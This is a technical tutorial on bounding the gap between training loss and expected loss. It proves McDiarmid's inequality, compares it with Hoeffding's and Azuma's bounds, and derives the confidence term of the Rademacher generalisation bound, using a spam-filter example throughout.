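# Bounding the gap between training loss and expected loss with McDiarmid's inequality

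## Training loss, expected loss and the worst-case gap

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on the average error that a trained model will make on new data. Training selects a model for its low error on one sample, so that error usually understates the error on new data. When the loss has a bounded range, a short argument from probability theory limits how far the training error can fall below the expected error. The limit holds for every model in a class at once, with a probability that the user chooses.

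### A spam filter and its two losses

Suppose a program sorts email into spam and ordinary mail. An example z = (x, y) is a message x together with its correct label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The sample S consists of n examples z_1, ..., z_n, drawn independently from a single unknown distribution that represents all the mail the filter will receive. A model h, also called a hypothesis, assigns a label h(x) to each message. The 0–1 loss ℓ(h, z) is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The argument works for any loss with values in an interval [0, B], where B is the loss range. For the 0–1 loss, B = 1.

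The expected loss R(h), or population risk, is the average of ℓ(h, z) over the distribution. The training loss R̂_S(h), or empirical risk, is the average over the sample:

R(h) = E ℓ(h, z),  R̂_S(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, z_i).

A filter that mislabels 300 of 10,000 training messages has a training loss of 0.03. Its expected loss is the probability that it mislabels a new message, and no one can compute that number from the sample.

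Training searches a hypothesis class H, for instance all filters that compare a spam score with a threshold. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, require the learner to choose this class before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone could look at the sample, declare a class containing only the best-fitting model, and wrongly apply a bound for a one-model class to a model selected using the data.

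### Hoeffding's bound for one model fixed in advance

Suppose that someone wrote the filter h before collecting any messages. Its losses on the sample are then independent random numbers in [0, B], each with mean R(h), so the training loss is correct on average and the only question is how far it strays. The answer rests on Hoeffding's lemma: if a random variable X lies in [a, b], then for every real λ

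E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ exp(λ²(b − a)²/8).

The proof uses the fact that X has variance at most (b − a)²/4. This holds because variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any constant, and no point of the interval is further than (b − a)/2 from its midpoint. Let C = X − EX and K(λ) = ln E exp(λC). Then K(0) = 0 and K′(0) = EC = 0. Differentiating twice shows that K″(λ) is the variance of C after we multiply the probability of each value c by exp(λc) and rescale the total to 1. This reweighting does not widen the range, so K″(λ) ≤ (b − a)²/4 for every λ. By Taylor's theorem, K(λ) = (λ²/2)K″(θ) for some θ between 0 and λ, so K(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8. Carnegie Mellon University's *Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021) contains a fuller version of this argument, whose reweighting trick goes back to Hoeffding.

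The lemma leads to a definition. A random variable X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ.

A normal variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so a sub-Gaussian variable has tails no heavier than a normal one. By the lemma, any loss with range B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, whatever its distribution. For the 0–1 loss, σ = 1/2, which is the standard deviation of a fair coin. If a filter errs 3% of the time, its loss has a standard deviation of only 0.17, but the lemma still gives σ = 1/2.

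To pass from one loss to the average of n losses, fix λ > 0. The gap R(h) − R̂_S(h) reaches ε exactly when exp(λΣ(R(h) − ℓ(h, z_i))) reaches exp(λnε). Markov's inequality limits the probability of this to the expectation of the first quantity divided by the second. Since the examples are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, and the lemma applies to each factor:

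P(R(h) − R̂_S(h) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε + nλ²B²/8).

Setting λ = 4ε/B² minimizes the right side, giving exp(−2nε²/B²), which is the bound in Hoeffding's inequality. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) identifies the exchange of expectation and product as the step that would fail without independence.

Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives a usable statement. With probability at least 1 − δ,

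R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the margin is 0.012. If a filter fixed in advance mislabels 3% of the messages in the sample, its expected loss is at most about 4.2%. This bound fails for at most 5% of samples.

*Foundations of machine learning* (Mohri et al., 2018) gives the two-sided version, which bounds the absolute gap and has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The book's worked example, a coin tossed 500 times with δ = 0.02, contains an error. It gives a margin of 0.048, calculated with ln 10, but 2/δ is 100, so the correct margin is 0.068. Hoeffding published the inequality in 1963, and according to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on the bounds in his paper until Talagrand supplied some missing factors in 1995.

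### Why the bound fails after training

Now suppose that a fair coin decides the label y of each message, regardless of its content, and that no message ever recurs. Training produces a lookup table that stores all n training pairs, returns the stored label for each of those messages, and returns 0 for every other message. Its training loss is 0, but its expected loss is 1/2 because no rule can predict a fair coin. With n = 10,000, someone who applied the formula for a fixed model would conclude with 95% confidence that the expected loss is below 0.012. The true value is about forty times larger. This conclusion is wrong for every training set, whereas a valid 95% confidence bound would fail for at most 5% of them.

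The mistake is to assume, before applying Hoeffding's lemma, that the loss on each training example has mean R(h). This is true for a fixed model, but the table's loss on each training example is 0 by construction, so its training loss concentrates at 0 instead of at its expected loss of 1/2. For less extreme models, the losses are usually not independent either, since replacing one training example can change the trained model and therefore its losses on all the others. Mohri et al. note that the trained hypothesis is a random variable that depends on S, and that the inequality applies only to a hypothesis that doesn't depend on S.

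The same gap can occur without noise in the labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David draw points uniformly from a square of area 2 and label those inside an inner square of area 1 as 1 and the rest as 0. A table that memorises the training points and answers 0 everywhere else again has training error 0 and expected error 1/2, although a simple rule would classify every point correctly. They also ask the reader to show that a thresholded polynomial can represent the same table, so choosing a familiar class of models does not by itself prevent the gap.

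The fixed-model bound can fail on training data even without memorisation. Suppose 1,000 filters, all fixed in advance, label messages by coin tosses, and we keep the one with the lowest training loss on 10,000 messages. Every filter has an expected loss of 1/2. The chance that a given filter's training loss is more than 0.012 below that is roughly 0.7%, well within the 5% allowed by Hoeffding's inequality. But among 1,000 filters, about seven will have a training loss that low, and we keep the lowest. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) applies the fixed-model formula to training data in its simulations, but only as a diagnostic for comparison, and separately measures how often the resulting limit holds.

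### Bounding the worst-case gap over a finite class

The remedy is to bound the largest gap in the class,

Φ(S) = sup over h in H of (R(h) − R̂_S(h)),

where the supremum is the least upper bound, or simply the maximum if H is finite. Whichever model ĥ training returns, it belongs to H, so R(ĥ) ≤ R̂_S(ĥ) + Φ(S). This holds for any training algorithm, including one that nobody understands. The cost is pessimism, because the largest gap may belong to a model that no sensible algorithm would return. In the noise example with H the class of all lookup tables, Φ(S) equals 1/2 on every sample however large n is. A correct bound on Φ(S) can therefore never give the false assurance of the previous calculation.

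If H contains N models, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound suffice. The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For each model, the gap reaches ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²/B²), so

P(Φ(S) ≥ ε) ≤ N exp(−2nε²/B²).

Setting the right side equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

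R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + B√(ln(N/δ)/(2n)).

For N = 1,000, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the margin is about 0.022, compared with 0.012 for one fixed model. The best of the thousand coin-tossing filters typically has a gap of about 0.016, which is within this margin. A class of a million models raises the margin to 0.029 because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises, the margin depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

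That logarithm can be bounded using description length, since a class whose members each have a description of k bits contains at most 2^k models. With B = 1, the margin reaches 1 and the bound becomes vacuous once k exceeds roughly 2.9 times the number of training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10⁹ bits can implement. This class is finite, but the margin drops below 1 only with about 350 million training examples.

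The margin is much smaller if some model in H has expected loss exactly 0 and training returns a model with training loss 0, though real data seldom meet this condition. A filter whose expected loss exceeds ε classifies n messages without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ exp(−εn). The union bound then gives a margin of ln(N/δ)/n instead of the square root, or about 0.001 for the same thousand filters.

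### Infinite classes

Even a filter that compares a spam score with a real-valued threshold belongs to an infinite class. The sum in the union bound is then infinite, and making each failure less probable does not help, as Kandasamy, Kiefel and Dorador (2023) observe in *Introduction to Radamacher complexity*.

Rounding the parameters makes an infinite class finite, so the finite-class bound applies. A linear filter on ten features has eleven parameters, and if a computer stores each in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^704 members. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class margin is 0.16. Storing each parameter in 128 bits raises the margin to 0.22, although the filters are practically the same. The number of members is therefore the wrong quantity to use in the bound, because it depends on the number format.

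The waste comes from adding up failures that overlap. Two thresholds with no message score between them label the whole sample identically, so their training losses agree, and if they are close enough their expected losses nearly agree too. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, gave the first general answer by counting distinct labellings instead of models. Their growth function m(r) is the largest number of ways in which the class can label r points. Thresholds can label r points in only r + 1 ways, out of 2^r conceivable ones. For 0–1 loss and n ≥ 2/ε², they proved

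P(sup over h of |R̂_S(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−ε²n/8).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved that the growth function either equals 2^r for every r or stays below r^k + 1 for some fixed k. In the second case, its logarithm grows slowly enough that the bound shrinks to zero as n increases. The class of all open subsets of an interval is in the first case. Like lookup tables, it can label any number of distinct points in every possible way, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted these results in 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971.

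Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* rewrites the theorem as a margin of √((8/n)(ln m(2n) + ln(4/δ))). For threshold filters with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.107. This is large, though finite even for an infinite class. For linear filters on ten features, the version in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives 0.28, which is larger than the margin from rounding to 64 bits. The constants are loose, and the growth function is based on the least favourable set of points, regardless of the distribution that produces the data.

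### The theorem to prove

A later approach replaces the count by Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the losses in the class can match random signs on data from the actual distribution. The target theorem holds for independent examples and losses in [0, B]. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2·(Rademacher complexity) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved this form for 0–1 loss. Their complexity term has a factor of one half only because they define the complexity with an extra factor of 2 and apply it to predictions of ±1 instead of losses. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, have since proved a version for the absolute gap in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. They assume losses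 between −b and b, so B = 2b, and their confidence term b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) equals the one above.

Binghamton University's *Rademacher complexity* presents the proof in the usual order. McDiarmid's inequality first shows that Φ(S) stays close to its average, and a comparison with a second, imaginary sample then bounds that average by twice the Rademacher complexity. In the finished bound, the training loss measures how well the model fits the sample, the complexity term accounts for choosing the model from a rich class, and the confidence term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The confidence term equals Hoeffding's margin for a single fixed model, 0.012 in the running example, so the complexity term is all that the bound adds for choosing among infinitely many models.

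## Proving McDiarmid's inequality

The first half of the proof must show that the worst-case gap Φ(S) stays close to its average. Hoeffding's inequality cannot do this, because it applies to sums of independent terms, and a supremum over a class of models is not such a sum. In 1989 Colin McDiarmid published an inequality that requires only a limit on how much any one example can change the result. Devroye (1991) presented it as an extension of Hoeffding's inequality to complicated functions that don't change much when any one input changes.

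### The statement

A function f of the sample has bounded differences c_1, ..., c_n if replacing the i-th example, while leaving the others alone, changes f by at most c_i, whatever the examples are. The constants must be finite, although *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (2026) extends the result to some unbounded differences. If the examples are independent and f has bounded differences, then for every t > 0

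P(f(S) − E f(S) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σc_i²).

The same bound holds for the probability that f falls at least t below its mean, since −f has the same bounded differences as f. Adding the two bounds shows that f differs from its mean by at least t in either direction with probability at most 2 exp(−2t²/Σc_i²). The examples need not share a distribution. When f is a sum of independent numbers, the i-th from an interval of length c_i, McDiarmid's inequality reduces to Hoeffding's inequality.

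Suppose that each of n messages comes from one of n senders, chosen uniformly and independently, and let f(S) be the number of senders with no message in the sample. This count is not a sum of independent terms, but changing the sender of one message changes it by at most 1, so every c_i is 1. The average count is n(1 − 1/n)^n, or about 3,679 for n = 10,000. The count can be anything from 0 to 9,999, but by McDiarmid's inequality it exceeds its average by 123 or more with probability below 5%. Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* describes the same problem in terms of collecting coupons.

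McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far a function is likely to be from its mean, even when the mean is unknown. Zhao's example is the chromatic number of a random graph on n vertices, which is the least number of colours that gives every pair of neighbouring vertices different colours. Redrawing all the edges at one vertex changes this number by at most 1, because one new colour for that vertex is always enough. The chromatic number therefore rarely differs from its mean by much more than √n. Shamir and Spencer proved this in 1987, a year before Bollobás showed roughly where the mean lies. The mean of Φ(S) is also unknown at this stage of the proof.

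### Revealing the examples one at a time

The proof follows the best prediction of f(S) as the examples arrive. Let

M_i = E[f(S) | z_1, ..., z_i]

be the expected value of f(S) given the first i examples. Before any example arrives, M_0 is the plain average E f(S), and after the last one, M_n is f(S) itself. Probabilists call this sequence the Doob martingale. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Writing D_i = M_i − M_{i−1} for the i-th increment, we have

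f(S) − E f(S) = D_1 + D_2 + ... + D_n,

and each D_i has mean zero given the examples before it.

With three messages and three senders, the average number of absent senders is 3 × (2/3)³ = 8/9. The first message leaves the prediction at 8/9 because all senders are alike. If the second message has the same sender as the first, the prediction rises to 4/3, and otherwise it falls to 2/3. The third message determines the count, which is 2 or 1 if the prediction was 4/3, and 1 or 0 if it was 2/3. The last increment is therefore 2/3 or −1/3 in the first case, and 1/3 or −2/3 in the second. Over both cases it ranges from −2/3 to 2/3, a spread of 4/3, but once the first two messages are known, its two possible values are only 1 apart.

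The general argument establishes the same fact for every step. Fix the first i − 1 examples, and let

g(a) = E f(z_1, ..., z_{i−1}, a, z_{i+1}, ..., z_n),

where the expectation averages over the later examples only. Because the examples are independent, learning that z_i = a does not alter the distribution of the later ones, so M_i = g(z_i). For any two values a and b of the i-th example,

g(a) − g(b) = E[f(..., a, z_{i+1}, ...) − f(..., b, z_{i+1}, ...)] ≤ c_i,

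because the two terms differ only in the i-th example. Given the past, M_i therefore lies in an interval of length at most c_i. Since M_{i−1} is a constant given the past, D_i lies in an interval [A_i, A_i + c_i], where A_i depends only on z_1, ..., z_{i−1}.

Raginsky and Sason (2012) note in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* that the equality M_i = g(z_i) follows from independence. No other step of the proof needs independence. They also note that if the examples come from an uncountable set, A_i is a random variable only under some regularity conditions.

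McDiarmid's inequality can fail when the messages are not independent. Suppose that all 10,000 messages are copies of the first, and let f be the average 0–1 loss of a filter that errs with probability 1/2. Changing one argument of f still changes its value by at most 1/10,000, so the inequality would limit the probability that f exceeds its mean by at least 1/2 to exp(−5000). But f is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it exceeds its mean by 1/2 half the time. The proof's bound on the increments fails because the first message determines all the others, which makes the first increment 1/2 or −1/2, a range of 1 instead of 1/10,000.

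### From the increments to the tail

Given the past, each increment has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c_i. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to this conditional distribution, gives for every real λ

E[exp(λD_i) | z_1, ..., z_{i−1}] ≤ exp(λ²c_i²/8).

The increments are not independent, so the expectation of a product of exponentials need not equal the product of the expectations, as it did in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Conditioning takes the place of that step. Given the first n − 1 examples, all increments except D_n are constants, so

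E exp(λ(D_1 + ... + D_n)) = E[exp(λ(D_1 + ... + D_{n−1})) · E[exp(λD_n) | z_1, ..., z_{n−1}]]
≤ exp(λ²c_n²/8) · E exp(λ(D_1 + ... + D_{n−1})).

Removing the remaining increments in the same way, from the last to the first, gives

E exp(λ(f(S) − E f(S))) ≤ exp(λ²Σc_i²/8).

The rest repeats the end of Hoeffding's proof. For λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(f(S) − E f(S) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + λ²Σc_i²/8),

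and the choice λ = 4t/Σc_i² minimises the right side. The exponent is then −4t²/Σc_i² + 2t²/Σc_i² = −2t²/Σc_i², which completes the proof.

Computers have checked proofs of McDiarmid's inequality in Isabelle and Lean. The Isabelle proof is in the Archive of Formal Proofs entry *McDiarmid_Inequality*, which identifies the result as Lemma 1.2 of McDiarmid's 1989 paper. The Lean proof is part of Sonoda and colleagues' proof of the full generalisation bound.

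### Variance proxy and failure probability

The bound on E exp(λ(f(S) − E f(S))) is more informative than the tail bound, and *Gaussian concentration, integral probability metrics, and coupling functionals for infinite lattice systems* (2026) presents the second as a consequence of the first. Comparing it with the definition of a sub-Gaussian variable shows that f(S) is sub-Gaussian with

σ² = Σc_i²/4.

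σ² is usually called the variance proxy, because it plays the role that the variance plays for a normal variable. The true variance of f(S) is at most σ². The increments of a martingale are uncorrelated, so the variance of f(S) is the sum of their variances, and a variable confined to an interval of length c_i has variance at most c_i²/4. For 10,000 senders, σ is 50, while the true standard deviation of the number of absent senders is about 31.

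In applications one usually chooses the failure probability δ first and wants the deviation. Setting exp(−2t²/Σc_i²) = δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f(S) ≤ E f(S) + √(Σc_i² ln(1/δ)/2).

The margin equals σ√(2 ln(1/δ)). For the absent senders it is 122 at δ = 0.05 and 263 at δ = 0.000001, so making the failure probability 50,000 times smaller little more than doubles the margin. When all the constants equal c, the margin is proportional to c√n, although changing all n examples could change f by as much as cn.

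The margin can be narrower because the proof only needs a limit on g(a) − g(b), which averages over the later examples. Zhao points out that this averaged difference may be much smaller than the worst-case change in f. In the sender example, a new sender in the i-th message adds to the final count only if no later message comes from that sender. The probability of this is (1 − 1/n)^(n−i), about 0.37 for the earliest messages and 1 for the last. Using these values in place of c_i = 1 reduces the sum of squares from n to about 0.43n, and the 5% margin from 122 to about 80.

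### Azuma's inequality and the factor of four

Many texts derive the result from Azuma's inequality of 1967, which covers any martingale whose increments satisfy |D_i| ≤ c_i. This condition does hold here. An interval that contains a variable with mean zero must itself contain zero, so if its length is c_i, the variable lies between −c_i and c_i. But the interval from −c_i to c_i has length 2c_i, and with that length Hoeffding's lemma gives exp(λ²c_i²/2) instead of exp(λ²c_i²/8). The same calculation as before then leads to

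P(f(S) − E f(S) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2Σc_i²)).

The exponent in Azuma's inequality is a quarter of the one in McDiarmid's. At a deviation where McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability to 5%, Azuma's limits it only to 47%. For a given δ, Azuma's margin is √(2Σc_i² ln(1/δ)), which is exactly twice as wide as McDiarmid's, or 245 absent senders instead of 122. If f is an average, with c_i proportional to 1/n, Azuma's inequality needs four times as many examples to give the same margin.

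Azuma's constant is still the right one under Azuma's assumptions. If each step of a martingale is c or −c on the toss of a fair coin, the possible increments are 2c apart, and Raginsky and Sason use the central limit theorem to show that the exponent is then exact. The bound is looser than necessary only when someone applies Azuma's inequality to a function with bounded differences and ignores that the increments lie in a shorter interval.

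The looser form still appears in new papers. Hefty, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving R(3, k) in just two bites*, a paper on Ramsey numbers, print exp(−t²/(2Σc_i²)) as "McDiarmid's Inequality". Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, give the version for fixed δ with the margin √(2Σc_i² ln(1/δ)). *Tight Bounds for Tusnády's Problem in the Plane* (2026) also uses the looser form, but notes that its constant is weaker. All three statements are valid because they only replace the sharper upper bound with a larger one.

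*Lipschitz Functions on Sparse Graphs II* (2026) states the sharp inequality but supports it only with the bound |M_i − M_{i−1}| ≤ c_i, which by itself yields Azuma's exponent. The sharp inequality still holds because the increments also lie in intervals of length c_i.

The constant matters when computing a numerical limit on a model's error, because doubling the margin can make the limit useless. It matters less in combinatorics, where most theorems describe growth rates, so Zhao reasonably tells students who wonder about it that "really, you should not care". Xia and Klusowski likewise state their main results only up to constant factors.

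A tail bound with a 2 in the denominator can look like Azuma's looser form without being looser than McDiarmid's. The bound of Sonoda and colleagues, exp(−ε²n/(2b²)), has McDiarmid's constant because their loss range is 2b.

### Two proofs without martingales

Proofs by quite different methods arrive at the same constant. Raginsky and Sason describe one that uses the entropy method, which starts from the quantity

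E[λf exp(λf)] − E[exp(λf)] · ln E exp(λf),

the entropy of exp(λf). When the inputs are independent, this entropy is at most the sum of n average entropies, each of which comes from varying one input while holding the others fixed. Let K(λ) = ln E exp(λ(f − E f)). Dividing the entropy by E exp(λf) gives λK′(λ) − K(λ). When only the i-th input varies, the corresponding ratio is at most λ²c_i²/8, by the same variance bound that proves Hoeffding's lemma. Adding up the contributions gives

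λK′(λ) − K(λ) ≤ λ²Σc_i²/8.

Dividing the left side by λ² gives the derivative of K(λ)/λ. Since K(λ)/λ tends to 0 as λ tends to 0, integrating from 0 gives K(λ) ≤ λ²Σc_i²/8, the same bound as in the martingale proof. This proof follows a method of Maurer. An earlier entropy proof gave a bound that was weaker by a factor of 8 in the exponent.

Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, set out a proof that goes back to Marton. It compares the actual distribution of the inputs with any other distribution and shows that the mean of f differs between them by at most √(DΣc_i²/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This again leads to the bound exp(λ²Σc_i²/8). Esposito and colleagues note that the result depends on the constants c_i but not on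 the inputs' distribution, so knowing the distribution can sometimes improve it.

### How sharp the inequality is

The 2 in the exponent is the largest constant that works for every function and every n. To see this, let f be the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, so that every c_i is 1. The variance of f is n/4, which equals the variance proxy, and f is nearly normal for large n. With a larger constant, the bound would fall below the normal tail for large enough deviations.

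The bound still exceeds the true probability, even for fair coins. At the deviation where McDiarmid's inequality gives 5%, the normal tail is about 0.7%. According to *On McDiarmid's concentration inequality* (Rio, 2013), Bentkus and Pinelis replaced the exponential with a multiple of the normal tail, and the best multiple then known was 5.70. That lowers the 5% only to about 4.1%, though the advantage grows for rarer events.

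Rio's own improvement matters most for very large deviations. Suppose that every c_i is 1, so that f can vary by at most n. The event f − E f ≥ n is impossible, because f would have to equal its maximum while its average equalled its minimum. Yet McDiarmid's inequality gives this event a limit of exp(−2n) instead of 0. The slack comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which replaces the exact worst case for a variable on an interval by the simpler function λ²/8. Rio keeps the exact worst case and obtains, for x between 0 and 1,

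P(f − E f ≥ nx) ≤ exp(−n · max{2x² + 4x⁴/9, (x² − 2x) ln(1 − x)}).

The second expression inside the maximum tends to infinity as x approaches 1, as it should. At ordinary confidence levels, the improvement is negligible. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, x is about 0.012, and the extra term reduces the probability bound by about one part in 10,000. *Deviation inequalities for contractive infinite memory processes* (2024) adapts this improved rate to sequences in which each value depends on the whole past.

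McDiarmid's bound can be much looser when the constants are very unequal. Rio gives an example with 100 inputs, where c_1 = 49 and every other c_i equals 1. Since Σc_i² = 2,500, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that f exceeds its mean by at least 75 at 0.011. But the first increment can contribute at most 49, so the other 99 inputs must contribute at least 26. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to those inputs alone gives a bound of about 10⁻⁶. A second theorem of Rio's, designed for unequal constants, lowers the bound to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

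Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, asked for the best possible bound: the largest value that P(f − E f ≥ t) can take over all functions with the given c_i and all independent inputs. For one input the answer is

1 − t/c_1 for 0 ≤ t ≤ c_1,

and a variable with two values attains it. Let f be t above its mean with probability p, and c_1 − t below it otherwise. The mean condition pt = (1 − p)(c_1 − t) then gives p = 1 − t/c_1. For two inputs with c_1 ≥ c_2 the optimal bound is

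1 − t/c_1 for 0 ≤ t ≤ c_1 − c_2,
(c_1 + c_2 − t)²/(4c_1c_2) for c_1 − c_2 ≤ t ≤ c_1 + c_2,

and zero for any larger t. With c_1 = c_2 = 1 and t = 1, the optimal value is 0.25, compared with McDiarmid's 0.37. Two fair coins attain it, since the number of heads exceeds its mean of 1 by 1 exactly when both land heads.

The comparison below sets every c_i to 1. The ratio of McDiarmid's bound to the optimum is smallest for a single input. For ten inputs and a deviation near the largest possible, McDiarmid's bound is about 900 times the optimum, while Rio's bound is within 26% of it.

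| Inputs | Deviation t | McDiarmid's bound | Rio's bound | Optimal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

When t is at most c_1 − c_2, the optimal bound for two inputs does not depend on c_2, whereas McDiarmid's bound always increases with c_2. Owhadi and colleagues found the same effect in a model of a steel ball striking a steel plate, where the area of the hole depends on the plate's thickness, the angle of impact and the speed. The constants for these inputs are 8.86, 4.17 and 7.20 mm² respectively, and the average hole area is at least 5.5 mm². McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability that the ball fails to pierce the plate to 66.4%. The optimal bound is 43.7%, and it would stay the same if the constant for the angle were zero.

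For four or more inputs, Owhadi and colleagues give an explicit formula only for deviations near the maximum. For smaller deviations, one must solve an optimisation problem that involves subsets of the 2^n corners of an n-dimensional cube, which is infeasible for a sample of 10,000 examples.

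## Finding the confidence term from the loss range and sample size

McDiarmid's inequality applies to the worst-case gap Φ(S) once we know how much a single example can change it. Let S′ be the sample that results from replacing the i-th example z_i of S with another example z_i′. For one model h, the expected loss stays the same and only one of the n terms in the training loss changes, so

(R(h) − R̂_S(h)) − (R(h) − R̂_S′(h)) = (ℓ(h, z_i′) − ℓ(h, z_i))/n.

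Both losses lie in an interval of length B, so no model's gap changes by more than B/n.

The largest gap may belong to different models before and after the replacement, but this does no harm. For any two bounded functions a and b on the class,

|sup a(h) − sup b(h)| ≤ sup |a(h) − b(h)|.

To prove this, note that every h satisfies a(h) ≤ b(h) + |a(h) − b(h)| ≤ sup b + sup |a − b|. The right side does not depend on h, so it is also an upper limit for sup a. Exchanging a and b gives the other direction. With the gaps on S as a and the gaps on S′ as b, we get

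|Φ(S) − Φ(S′)| ≤ B/n.

Suppose that, with 10,000 messages and 0–1 loss, filter A has the largest gap, 0.0160, and filter B has a gap of 0.0159. Replacing one message might lower A's gap to 0.0159 and raise B's to 0.0160. B would then have the largest gap, which would still be 0.0160. Replacing any one message can't change the largest gap by more than 0.0001.

LORIA's *Bounding deviations with Rademacher averages*, a web page from a French computer science laboratory, derives the same constant by comparing the two functions that attain the suprema. An infinite class may have no such functions. Suppose that all mail is ordinary, that spam scores are uniform on [0, 1], and that a filter flags every score at or above a threshold t. As t falls towards a score in the sample, the gap rises, but it drops by 1/n when t reaches that score, so no threshold attains the supremum. The proof above avoids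 this problem because it doesn't require a maximising model.

The proof compares losses of the same model on two examples, so B only has to bound the range of each model's loss separately. If one model's losses lie in [0, 1] and another's in [5, 6], B is 1 for this step. But each range must cover every loss that could occur, including losses larger than any in the sample.

McDiarmid's inequality also requires the supremum to be a random variable, which is not guaranteed when the class contains uncountably many models. Sonoda and colleagues prove their theorem first for countable classes, then extend it to classes in which the loss on each example varies continuously with the parameters and a countable set of parameters comes arbitrarily close to all the others. The supremum over that countable set then equals the supremum over the whole class. The 0–1 loss of a threshold filter is not continuous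 in the threshold, but the supremum over rational thresholds still equals the supremum over all real ones.

With c_i = B/n for every i, the sum Σc_i² is n · B²/n² = B²/n. McDiarmid's inequality becomes

P(Φ(S) ≥ E Φ(S) + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/B²),

and setting the right side equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term, the confidence term, does not depend on the size or richness of the class H, because one example has the same small influence on every model's training loss. The richness of H affects only the average E Φ(S). For a single model fixed in advance, that average is zero and the result is Hoeffding's bound.

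### How the term changes with B, n and δ

The confidence term is proportional to B, falls as 1/√n and grows only as √ln(1/δ). For B = 1 its values are:

| Examples n | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1224 | 0.1517 | 0.2628 |
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.0480 | 0.0831 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.0152 | 0.0263 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.0026 |

A hundred times as many examples make the term ten times smaller. To bring it down to a chosen value ε, one needs

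n ≥ B² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

For B = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the required sample size is 14,979. Halving ε to 0.005 raises it to 59,915, about four times as many examples. Keeping ε at 0.01 but reducing δ to 10⁻⁶ raises it to 69,078, so making the failure probability 50,000 times smaller takes fewer than five times as many examples.

If blocking an ordinary message has a loss of 10 and letting spam through has a loss of 1, the loss range is 10, and with 10,000 examples the term is 0.122 instead of 0.0122. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 1.5 million examples. Dividing every loss by ten would reduce the term to 0.0122 again, but the bound would be no more informative because the training and expected losses would shrink by the same factor. A large B is a real problem when large losses are possible but rare, because the term depends on the largest possible loss and not on how often it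 occurs. Inequalities that use the variance can give a smaller term in that case.

### Constants that make the term too large

Published bounds often have a larger confidence term than the derivation requires. One cause is a condition on the absolute value of the loss. The theorem of Sonoda and colleagues assumes only that |ℓ| ≤ b, which allows a loss range of 2b, so its confidence term is

b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

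This is correct for losses that take both signs. But applying it to a loss in [0, 1] with b = 1 gives 0.0245 in the running example, twice the necessary value. The simplest fix is to use the loss's true range in the bounded-differences step, which gives b/n for a loss in [0, b].

Another remedy is to subtract 1/2 from every loss, which leaves all the gaps unchanged and allows b = 1/2. Whether this shift affects the complexity term depends on how Rademacher complexity is defined. Sutherland (2025), in the course notes *Rademacher Complexity*, notes that a constant shift leaves it unchanged, since the shift only adds a multiple of the average random sign, whose mean is zero. That argument fails for definitions with an absolute value inside the supremum, such as Sonoda and colleagues'. Under their definition, with n = 10,000, a class whose only member is a perfect filter has complexity 0 before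 the shift and about 0.004 after it.

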